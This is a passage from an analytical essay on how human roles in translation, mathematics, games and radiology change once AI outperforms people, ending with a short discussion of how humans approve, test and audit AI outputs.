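Sworn translators have the clearest legal protection. In countries such as Germany, Spain and France, official documents like birth certificates and diplomas often need a translation by someone authorised by a court or ministry, who signs it and is responsible for it. An unsigned machine translation doesn't meet this requirement even if every word is right, so the role persists because of the law rather than the translator's accuracy.

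As in radiology, though, requiring a signature keeps the translator's role in place but doesn't prevent the hours from shrinking. Certificates are short and repetitive, so a machine can easily draft the translation for the translator to check and sign, and the fee may fall if clients realise how little time this takes.

Court interpreters have legal protection, and the practical case for keeping them is stronger. Under a 1978 American law, federal courts use certified interpreters in proceedings that the government brings, with limited exceptions, and a 2010 EU directive gives suspects the right to interpretation. A court interpreter deals with dialect, interruptions and people who mumble, and a mistranslated answer may influence the jury before anyone corrects it. Speech was also the hardest material in the 2025 WMT contest, though the contest used short YouTube clips, which give only a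 rough idea of how a machine would do in court. If speech systems improve enough, the main reasons to keep human interpreters would be the legal rule and the defendant's right to understand the trial.

In hospitals, accuracy and liability are hard to separate. A mistake about an allergy can kill, and neither the doctor nor the patient can tell that the interpreter has made one. A 2024 US health department rule requires hospitals that take federal money to have a qualified human translator review machine translations of critical texts. Because the rule allows machines to write the translation, it protects reviewing more than translating. Patients may also trust a person in the room more, particularly with bad news, but when a hospital is short of interpreters at night, the alternative to a machine is a relative or nobody.

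Diplomatic interpreting depends more on trust. Each side usually brings its own interpreter, who keeps secrets, knows the background and can tell whether a vague phrase was vague on purpose. The interpreter's cost is also tiny compared with what is at stake. These are reasons to expect the role to last, but they don't show that people do it better than machines. Governments don't run trials comparing the two at summits.

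Manufacturers can be sued if a mistranslation in safety-critical text, such as an aircraft manual or instructions for a medical device, injures somebody, so they have a reason to pay for a careful check. Machine translation's weakness on expert terminology in the English–Turkish contest suggests that human checkers still catch errors. People are still needed for accuracy, and liability may keep them in the role after that need ends. Manufacturers also reuse approved sentences from one manual to the next, so a new edition may contain little to translate.

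### Literature

Taste ought to protect literary translators more than anyone else, because two good translations of the same novel can differ on every page, and you can't tell which is better by counting errors. The freelance platform results fit this, since demand held up better for cultural and emotional texts.

Readers do not always prefer a human translation. Ana Guerberof-Arenas and Antonio Toral (2024) gave 223 people a Kurt Vonnegut story in Catalan, Dutch or English. Those given a translation read one made from scratch by a person, a machine translation that a person had corrected (post-editing), or raw machine output. Catalan readers found the human translation the most engaging and enjoyable. Dutch readers scored the post-edited version higher than the human one, and those who read the story in English liked it best.

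This evidence comes from only one story, and the machine translation was worse than today's. It suggests that readers notice the difference between a good translation and a poor one, but don't reliably prefer a version a person translated from scratch. A publisher could respond by using post-editing for crime and romance novels and saving its best translators for books that people read mainly for their style.

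Readers who know who translated a book may still care, as chess fans care who is playing. But most covers don't name the translator, so any such preference has little chance to affect sales. Translators with a following are in a stronger position, as are those who find foreign books and persuade publishers to buy them. Finding books requires taste in what is worth translating, and similar judgment matters in mathematical research.

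Publishers also have legal reasons to use human translators. American copyright law protects only human authorship, so a publisher that issued a raw machine translation of an old classic might be unable to stop a competitor from copying it. Living authors can also insist on a human translator in their contracts, but neither copyright law nor such a contract gives the translator any power over the fee.

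### More translation without more translators

In 2016 Google said its service was translating more than 100 billion words a day. A person translating from scratch manages perhaps 2,500 words a day, so the same output would have taken about 40 million full-time translators. Nobody would have hired that many, so almost all of that text would have gone untranslated without the machine.

Some of the extra translation is valuable. *Breaking the Language Barriers* found that American financial analysts made more accurate forecasts about companies with large foreign operations after Google Translate added the relevant language. The improvement was greater for analysts with limited language skills or few resources for handling foreign information. Machine translation complemented the analysts' work without involving a translator.

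Translation company revenues don't show a comparable boom. Frey writes that the American industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, an increase of about 10%. American prices rose by about 18% over the same period, so revenue fell in real terms. The figures may not be American, because $33.5 billion was also a well-known estimate of the world market in 2012. They are poor evidence of how much translation people bought, and they leave out free translation.

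The contrast with radiology comes down to how much of the extra work passes through a person. The hours of human work a field needs are

hours = *V* × *s* × *t*

where *V* is the volume of work, *s* the share that a person handles and *t* the time each handled item takes. Suppose a company starts translating ten times as much text, sends only one word in twenty to a translator, and has that translator post-edit in half the time. The hours change by a factor of 10 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.25. The company needs a quarter of the translators it had before, despite the enormous growth in volume.

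In radiology, *s* has stayed close to 1 and AI has barely reduced *t*, so more scans have meant more work for radiologists. But no general rule requires a person to approve a translated hotel review or product description, and most readers will accept a few mistakes in one.

The job was also easy to divide. Garicano and colleagues would call much commercial translation a weak bundle, because agencies were already paying freelancers by the word for text that arrived and left as a file. An agency could hand the translating to a machine without reorganising anything else. Interpreters' work is harder to split, since whoever interprets a medical consultation also has to notice when the patient hasn't understood.

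## Mathematics in 2026: choosing problems, checking proofs and judging worth

A company that buys a translation seldom cares how the translator produced it. Mathematicians want to know whether a theorem is true, but they also want to understand why. The two usually came together, because someone had to understand a proof to find it. In 2026, AI proved famous conjectures with proofs that nobody yet understands. People still have to decide what is worth proving and check that a proof shows what it is supposed to. There are now a few months of evidence about how long they will keep those jobs.

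### What AI proved

In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite after a finite time. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with AI, released a proof that needs no force. OpenAI had released hundreds of other results in October. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that one of them disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Most computer scientists had believed it. Another proof established that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Alpöge's proof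 of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude, followed on 20 November.

### Choosing a problem and a way to attack it

The Riemann, Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. A committee had already chosen them, so picking them in 2026 required no taste. Many of OpenAI's October results also answered well-known questions. These successes show that AI can solve problems people already considered important, but provide little evidence about whether it can find important problems itself.

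AI has changed who decides when to attack a problem. A company with enough computing power can now settle a field's main questions whether or not researchers in that field want it to. The Association for Human Mathematics complains in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". An advisory group of mathematicians had, according to the association, said that AI companies should not try advanced problems on their internal models, but OpenAI did so anyway.

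People contributed more to the choice of method. OpenAI's mathematicians directed about 10,000 AI agents working on Navier–Stokes, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The Rundown AI reports that researchers redirected resources during the work and combined intermediate insights. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge set the direction and Claude made the crucial suggestion, a chain of steps using theta lifts (a technique for carrying objects from one part of number theory to another), according to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026).

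By contrast, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Expert direction seems to matter most on the hardest problems. But nobody has shown whether Claude would have proved the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge, so it is hard to say how much his direction added.

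The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows how valuable a good research direction can be. What's new's *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* explains that before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using AI to extend work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa on blowups with an outside force. OpenAI says it began its own effort on 1 September, a week before it announced the proof, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Buckmaster questioned whether the company had used directions from the pair's unpublished work, some of which had passed through OpenAI's tools.

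OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it became public. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the company as saying it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it thinks this is unlikely. OpenAI has also said that Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model that found the proof.

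The company has credited both men for concurrent work on a related problem and offered to recognise their priority. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* treats the offer as a sign that the complaint had some basis. A company might equally make such an offer to end a damaging argument, so it is weak evidence of copying. Either way, a mathematician with a promising idea now has a good reason to keep it out of an AI company's tools, because the company may be able to turn it into a proof within days.

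### How a computer checks a proof

In a formal proof, the author writes every definition and every step in a language such as Lean. A step can cite any result already in a library. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib, the main Lean library, contains nearly 300,000 theorems. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the previous ones by the rules of logic. Anyone who trusts the kernel can believe the theorem without following the proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

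Formal proofs used to take too much labour for everyday use. Formalizing Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal version of the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The kernel is also software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in bug discoveries in 2026, after AI became very good at finding them. Lean's developers already recommended running each proof through several independently written checkers. Breitner added a checker that comes with a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that it can never accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's proof passed this checker, Lean's own kernel and several others.

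A valid proof can still prove the wrong thing. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard gives a formal version that leaves out the word "positive", in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean counts zero among the natural numbers, so this version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The opposite statement is therefore true:

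there are natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* ≥ 3, such that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ

Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, but anyone who announced that proof as a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem would be wrong.

Any mathematician who knows Lean would notice the missing word, but many statements are much longer. One current attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, another Clay problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. The Riemann hypothesis was easier because Mathlib already had a version that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version.

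Buzzard also looked at the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" next to the paper could easily assume it did.

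Physicists and mathematicians found a subtler gap in the Yang–Mills work. OpenAI gave its proof to a committee of five experts, including Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the problem. The committee explains in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that a computer had already checked that the proof was valid, so the hard part was deciding whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

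Here people clearly improved on what a machine produced. Radiologists who overrule a machine sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, but the committee did not face this problem because its members did not have to second-guess the proof's steps. They needed to know what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory and to have enough authority for others to accept their answer.

The need for such checks may shrink, because once experts have vetted a definition and added it to Mathlib, every later proof can use it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends that subject experts guide the growth of these libraries. But AI now writes definitions too. Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills thousands of pages. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated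 definitions determine what its formal statement means, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked all the important ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

### A proof too long to read

Alpöge released no readable version of his proof because the written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone reading 20 pages a day would need more than 34 years to finish. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years. Clay's prize rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

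Explaining the proof is therefore a lot of work, and for now it requires people who know the field. AI may eventually write most of the explanations too, but people would still be needed as readers, because an explanation fails if no mathematician can follow it.

AI also helps people check proofs written the old way. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo appeared online. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it.

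### What young mathematicians expect

In the autumn of 2026, three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed early-career mathematicians about AI. They had planned a small survey for a letter to their department, but it spread to nearly 60 institutions, and 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers replied. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had recently fallen. More than three-quarters said the speed of AI's progress was reducing their motivation, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026). Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) also reports that 76.3% expected academic posts to be harder to get.

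*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) quotes the survey question, which asked about the probability of continuing, whereas DeepTech describes the main result as a falling desire to stay. Someone may still love mathematics but expect to leave because no department will hire them. The survey also can't show how many people will actually leave, and those worried about AI were probably more likely to share and complete it. However, almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the mood may have worsened since.

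More than half of the respondents who used AI for research said they didn't like doing so, yet more than 60% paid for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents, or roughly 46 people, spent $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish.

That race makes less sense once AI can produce a decent result within an hour. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), of MIT, say in *Mathematics of the Future* that it now can. A paper no longer proves that its author is a good mathematician, and they want departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when hiring. Universities also employ mathematicians to teach, so AI-written proofs needn't mean fewer jobs. But departments have used proofs to decide who gets those jobs, and young mathematicians who spent years learning to produce them can't be sure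 what departments will judge them on next.

### Whether taste stays human

In *Math 2.0*, the Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) explains that proofs were the first part of the job to be automated because a computer can check them, the work needs no physical experiments, and there is a huge literature to train on. He finds AI much weaker where success is subjective or data are scarce. He also argues that solving problems was always a proxy for deeper goals, one that worked well while proofs were scarce. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, he assumes that AI can do research-level mathematics and asks what those goals are. Etingof and Gerovitch answer that mathematicians should concentrate on understanding, judgment, vision and communication, and look after a shared mathematical culture.

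Similar assurances have proved unreliable. In February 2026 another Fields medallist, Martin Hairer, thought mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In September the computer scientist Amit Sahai wrote in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026) that the systems he worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas". Claude's contribution to the Riemann proof is a more concrete example. Having a new idea for a proof is a different skill from choosing a good problem, but people had expected both to stay human for similar reasons.

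Taste in mathematics is partly a forecast, since mathematicians who call a problem deep usually expect work on it to produce methods useful elsewhere. AI could learn to make this forecast from old papers that show which problems produced such methods. But the feedback would arrive years late, and citations are a crude measure of worth. A system trained to choose problems that attract citations might learn to choose fashionable ones, the same trouble with proxies that Tao describes.

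Taste is also a matter of what people want to know. Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that mathematicians should decide what they want to happen to their subject instead of asking, like spectators, what will happen. Machines' greater skill can't make that decision mistaken, just as a Go engine can't determine which of two equally good moves a player should enjoy. But wanting to understand something doesn't give mathematicians a say over what OpenAI's agents work on or oblige a university to pay them.

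All this evidence covers only months, and even the best-informed people have misjudged the pace. According to DeepTech, Tao guessed in October that people and AI would together prove the Riemann hypothesis around 2050. Alpöge announced his proof a month later. A proper test of taste would have mathematicians and AI systems each propose new problems, without telling anyone which came from whom. Researchers would then wait several years to see whose problems other mathematicians found useful.

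## What explains the pattern across the cases

Machines have been stronger than people at chess for almost thirty years and at mathematics for only a few months, so any comparison of the domains will be uneven. The table marks a role as grown if people now do more of it, or if it matters more to the result, than before machines surpassed people. "Unclear" means the evidence is mixed or nobody has collected it. Chess has two columns because people's roles depend so much on whether the rules allow engines.

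| Role | Chess, engines banned | Chess, engines allowed | Go | Poker | Radiology | Translation | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the answer | Grown | Gone | Unclear | Grown | Grown | Shrunk | Shrunk |
| Preparation | Grown | Unclear | Grown | Grown | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Performance under pressure | Grown | Shrunk | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
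| Teaching | Unclear | Unclear | Shrunk | Unclear | Grown | Unclear | Unclear |
| Finding the machine's flaws | Unclear | Shrunk | Grown | Unclear | Grown | Grown | Grown |
| Accountability | Grown | Unclear | Unclear | Grown | Grown | Shrunk | Unclear |
| Taste | Unclear | Unclear | Shrunk | Unclear | Unclear | Shrunk | Unclear |

"Gone" refers to a role's effect on results. People still play correspondence chess for pleasure, but their choice of moves no longer visibly decides the top events. The marks for poker apply to live tournaments. In radiology, finding flaws means testing a program on a hospital's own patients and working out which of its warnings are false. In translation, it mostly means correcting the machine's output, which is called post-editing.

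Half the cells in the table are unclear, largely because nobody publishes counts of coaches or measures composure. Taste has not clearly grown anywhere, although many people expect it to be the last thing machines take over. A good explanation has to account for the contrasts in the top row, which are the sharpest.

### Whether the person still adds anything

Correspondence chess is the strongest evidence against the most hopeful explanation, that a skilled person can always improve a machine's work. The only wins in the last completed world final came after an opponent's death. Tournament chess shows that a role can also last without such improvement, since grandmasters draw crowds without having to improve on an engine.

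In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments to see how often people add something. The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

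On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were stronger than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows this contrast. Participants from the same pool worked on different tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI when spotting fake hotel reviews, and 81% alone and 90% with it when identifying birds. The override formula implies that participants replaced at least 5% of the AI's correct answers about hotels with wrong ones, but corrected at least 63% of its errors about birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people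 who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine.

Comparing the team with the better of two scores sets the bar slightly too high, because the better score is partly due to luck. But that luck can't produce a clear gain in one group of experiments and a clear loss in the other. A more important limit is that in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of organising the work.

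The pattern is similar with newer models. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*). Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The confidence interval for this second result (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps the earlier one, so this isn't evidence that teamwork has got worse. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, though a second AI model from a different family also audited samples, and its results mostly matched.

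In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This fits the Swedish mammography trial, where AI decided which exams needed a second reader. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the 2024 review found only three experiments that fixed the division in advance.

People can also improve results without having the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Pooling answers from people and AI models gave better diagnoses than either group produced alone, because the two made different mistakes. Pooling helps only if the person is right reasonably often when the machine is wrong. That is still true of doctors in many cases, but a grandmaster who disagrees with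 Stockfish is almost never right.

Added skill therefore explains some of what remains for people in radiology, post-editing and mathematics. It doesn't explain why anyone pays to watch chess.

### Who cares that a person did it

Tournament audiences want a contest between people, and an engine can't supply one. Commercial translation is the hardest case for this explanation, because someone reading a hotel description in Korean wants to know whether breakfast is included and doesn't care who translated it.

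In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work by a person than for work by an AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which people saw the same works under different labels. Participants rated paintings as less beautiful, less profound and worth less when they believed an AI had made them. In one study, the AI label lowered ratings even though participants said the works were indistinguishable.

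The preference for human work looks much weaker when measured by what people will pay. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Those who believed it was AI-written rated it lower, but they spent as long reading it as the others did and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it.

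Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, built a small market to test taste and the preference for human work. Participants spent three rounds telling an AI coding agent how to improve a simple computer game, trying the result each time. For the competing version, a language model wrote the agent one instruction without testing the game. Other participants then said how much they would pay to play each game instead of the basic version, under rules that rewarded honest answers.

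In the first study, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for people's. They also offered less for games by professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, than for the AI's, though the gap was smaller. The professionals had expected buyers to offer 17 cents more for their games than for the AI's. Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative, which is evidence against the idea that people will keep the creative part of a job and hand over the routine part.

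Telling buyers who had designed each game made almost no difference to the AI's lead, which was 6.8 cents when they didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents on that change, so buyers may have had a modest preference for human designers. Any such preference was too weak to cancel the AI's lead.

The label also meant less than "human-made" usually does, because the AI agent wrote the code for every game. Buyers were choosing a minute's entertainment made either by an AI alone or by an AI following a stranger's instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann question how far the result extends to music or books, where buyers often follow a particular artist.

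Uniqueness may matter more than human effort in general. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Being one of a kind added 44% to the value of a human-made print but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one. A world championship match is similarly unique, but a hotel description isn't. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026), which supports certifying human work, rates the claim that labels certifying such work raise willingness to pay as "supported in bounded domains". Even this qualified rating may overstate the effect for cheap, everyday products.

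Imas nevertheless expects this preference to support many jobs. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people should have more to spend on teaching, care, hospitality and other services where the person is part of the product. These sectors already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes, rather than changing prices, account for more than three-quarters of past shifts in spending between sectors.

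The economist Philip Trammell replied in the comments that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages but still spend almost nothing on human performers, because inventors keep giving them other things to buy. He adds in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that time spent with a human performer is time not spent on alternatives that may be far better. Chess partly supports both economists. Millions of people play and watch it, but one match can entertain all of them, and the prize fund for the world title match is only $2.5 million.

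### Law and demand

Growing demand alone can't explain why radiologists have fared better than translators, because demand for translation grew far more. The law helped ensure that doctors read the extra scans, at least in America, but growth was faster in Britain, so American payment rules weren't the main cause. Sworn translation shows that a rule requiring a human signature can preserve a role even when the work takes fewer hours.

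Law and demand also affect each other. Companies translate so much text because they don't have to pay a person to approve it. If a translator had to sign every page, translators would handle a much larger share of the work, but companies would translate far less. In radiology, the price of every scan includes a doctor's time because a doctor has to sign the report. Demand has grown anyway because patients rarely pay that price themselves and doctors have other reasons to order scans.

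If governments removed the requirement, growing demand might not protect radiologists, because Langlotz's central estimate of the time AI could save outweighs even England's recent growth in complex scans. A health system that dropped the requirement for normal chest X-rays and then counted its radiologists would test this much better than any forecast.

### Jobs whose tasks depend on one another

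Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist whom Willison quotes, has suggested that radiology doesn't fit the model of jobs as bundles of tasks. He knew of no task at which radiologists beat AI, yet their numbers were growing. That understates the radiologists' ability, since they beat the software in some mammography studies and did better than CheXpert on X-rays where its predictions were uncertain. But he is right that counting the tasks a machine can do is a poor way to predict employment.

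Gans and Goldfarb offer a reason in their O-ring model, in which doing one task badly reduces the value of all the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through it. A worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks, and the quality of each is *a* times the hours spent on it. Output is the product of all the qualities, so with equal time on each task it is

(*ah*/*n*)ⁿ

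If machines take over *k* tasks and do each with quality *θ*, the worker has more time for the rest, and output becomes

*θ*ᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker spends two hours a day on each of four tasks, all at a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. A machine then takes over one task and does it equally well. The worker now spends two hours and forty minutes on each of the other three, their quality rises to 4/3, and output rises to (4/3)³, or 2.37. Output would still be 1 if the machine's quality were only 0.42.

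If the machine takes over three tasks, the worker spends all eight hours on the last one, which raises both the quality of that task and total output to 4. Automating that task too, at a quality of 1, would cut output back to 1. The last human task is therefore the most valuable in this model. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) also argues that bottlenecks can make automation good for workers, provided the machines vastly outperform them.

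These large gains depend on quality rising in proportion to time. A radiologist who spends four times as long advising one surgeon won't give advice that is four times as good. If extra time adds little, the hospital can have each radiologist cover more patients, so it will need fewer radiologists unless it gets more patients. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans accepts that demand matters and that employers may redesign the job. A hospital might combine advising doctors with supervising the AI, or give each task to a separate specialist.

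The model fits the contrast between translators and radiologists fairly well. An agency that pays a translator by the word is mostly buying one task, so automating that task leaves the translator little else to concentrate on. Imas adds that employers have more reason to automate a job with few tasks, because they save the whole wage once the last task is automated. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, even though AI can already do more of a consultant's tasks.

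People may keep doing some tasks that machines could do because the practice keeps them good at other tasks. *Workflows and Automation* shows that automating the first few tasks in a group linked in this way may achieve little, since workers still do some of them for practice. For example, radiologists who stopped reading ordinary scans might gradually get worse at advising on difficult ones.

But a job like this can look safe until shortly before it disappears. A reader of Imas's essay noted that an employer may ignore a job while 19 of its 20 tasks still need a person, then automate the last task as soon as the other 19 are automated. Demirer and colleagues find something similar in multi-step work, where AI brings gains only once it can complete a long chain of steps. Steady employment in radiology is therefore weak evidence about what happens after AI can read most scans alone.

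Pay depends on which tasks machines take over. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that automating a job's easy tasks raises the value of the remaining expertise, while automating the hard ones lets more people do the job and lowers wages. Post-editing machine translations only partly fits this argument. Machines now do the drafting, which took expertise, but catching a fluent mistranslation also takes expertise. Agencies still pay less for post-editing, perhaps because many clients can't tell a careful editor from a careless one.

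### Whether chess and other games mislead

Chess may be too favourable a case to generalise from, because it had cheap online play, popular streamers and a hit television series. Other games that machines mastered have fared worse. In checkers, the program Chinook became the man–machine world champion in 1994, and in 2007 its developers proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. People still hold championships, but few outsiders follow them. Checkers had lost much of its public before Chinook, however, so the program did not cause most of the decline.

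Backgammon programs reached the level of the best players in the 1990s, and people still compete for prize money. In shogi, or Japanese chess, a program beat the holder of a top title in 2017. Newspapers kept sponsoring professional tournaments, and the young champion Sota Fujii became a celebrity in Japan during the same years. Neither game had a boom like that of chess, however. Being overtaken by a machine doesn't seem to destroy a contest that people enjoy or bring it an audience.

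The selection problem is worse outside games. Researchers can study chess players and radiologists because there are still plenty of them. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand, and almost nobody does that for a living now. A fair sample of the work machines have taken over would include many such jobs, so the single "gone" in the table greatly understates how often roles disappear.

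Games are sport, while most employers are buying a result, so we can learn almost nothing about the future of accountants from the size of a chess audience. But correspondence chess has hardly any audience, so its draws are informative about human skill. KataGo's weakness against rings would be just as real if nobody watched Go. Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it unusually easy to train a machine to play them. They are a better guide to work with answers a computer can check, such as proving theorems, than to work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

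### Whether joint work is only a stage

Perhaps people and machines work well together only while the machines are catching up. *Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2023) divides the history of each domain into three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI. In the cyborg period, the two have different strengths, and teams of both beat either alone. In the AI period, a person adds nothing or makes the result worse.

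In a comment on the essay, the writers suggest asking how best to spend $1,000 on a project. The best plan spends all of it on people in the human period and all of it on machines in the AI period. In between, the best plan pays for both, and would still do so if either became ten times cheaper or more expensive.

By this test, correspondence chess has probably entered the AI period, since better hardware would help a player more than a grandmaster's advice would. Readers disputed this in the comments, and one argued that a human–engine team can't be worse than the engine because the person can always play the engine's move. That is true of a person who never overrules the engine, but that person contributes no chess judgment.

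The length of the middle stage varies widely. In chess it may have lasted about two decades, starting with Kasparov's first experiment in 1998. Kulveit and colleagues say Go had one too, but engines overtook the professionals so quickly that it must have been short. Post-editing and the hardest mathematics seem to be in the middle stage now, while routine translation has largely left it.

This is a strong objection to relying on added skill, but it doesn't apply to roles that never depended on improving the machine's output. The essay lists chess and Go among the domains where people have become obsolete, but its stages describe who finds the best moves. Shin Jin-seo and Gukesh Dommaraju still make a living from these games because audiences pay for something else.

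Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how spending in each field splits between people and AI over time. Translation agencies could do this easily, because their invoices separate human editing from machine translation. If the human share of spending stopped falling while the machines kept improving, that would be evidence against the view that joint work is temporary.

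## What the cases predict for people who check AI systems

A person who checks an AI's work is in much the same position as a radiologist who reads a scan after the AI has, or a correspondence chess player who can veto the engine's moves. If people can improve a machine's work only for a while, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest, checkers may soon have little to add. But some kinds of checking don't require the checker to be good at the machine's task.

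### Three kinds of checking

The most familiar kind is approving each output, where a person sees every diagnosis, loan decision or program change before it takes effect and can overrule it. Testing means searching for a system's flaws, usually before release, by giving it difficult or unusual inputs. Auditing means examining a sample of results afterwards, when events may have shown which were right. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides oversight similarly in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, into checks before release, monitoring during use and investigation after something goes wrong.

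A person who approves outputs has to meet the override condition, which means fixing more errors than they introduce. The second column of the table assumes a reviewer who catches 40% of the machine's errors. The third column shows how many random tests the machine must pass without a mistake before a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is no higher than a given level. The number of tests is roughly 3 divided by that error rate.

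| Machine's accuracy | Right answers the reviewer can afford to spoil | Random tests it must pass | Errors in an audit of 1,000 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.1% | 60 | 50 |
| 99% | 0.4% | 300 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.04% | 3,000 | 1 |

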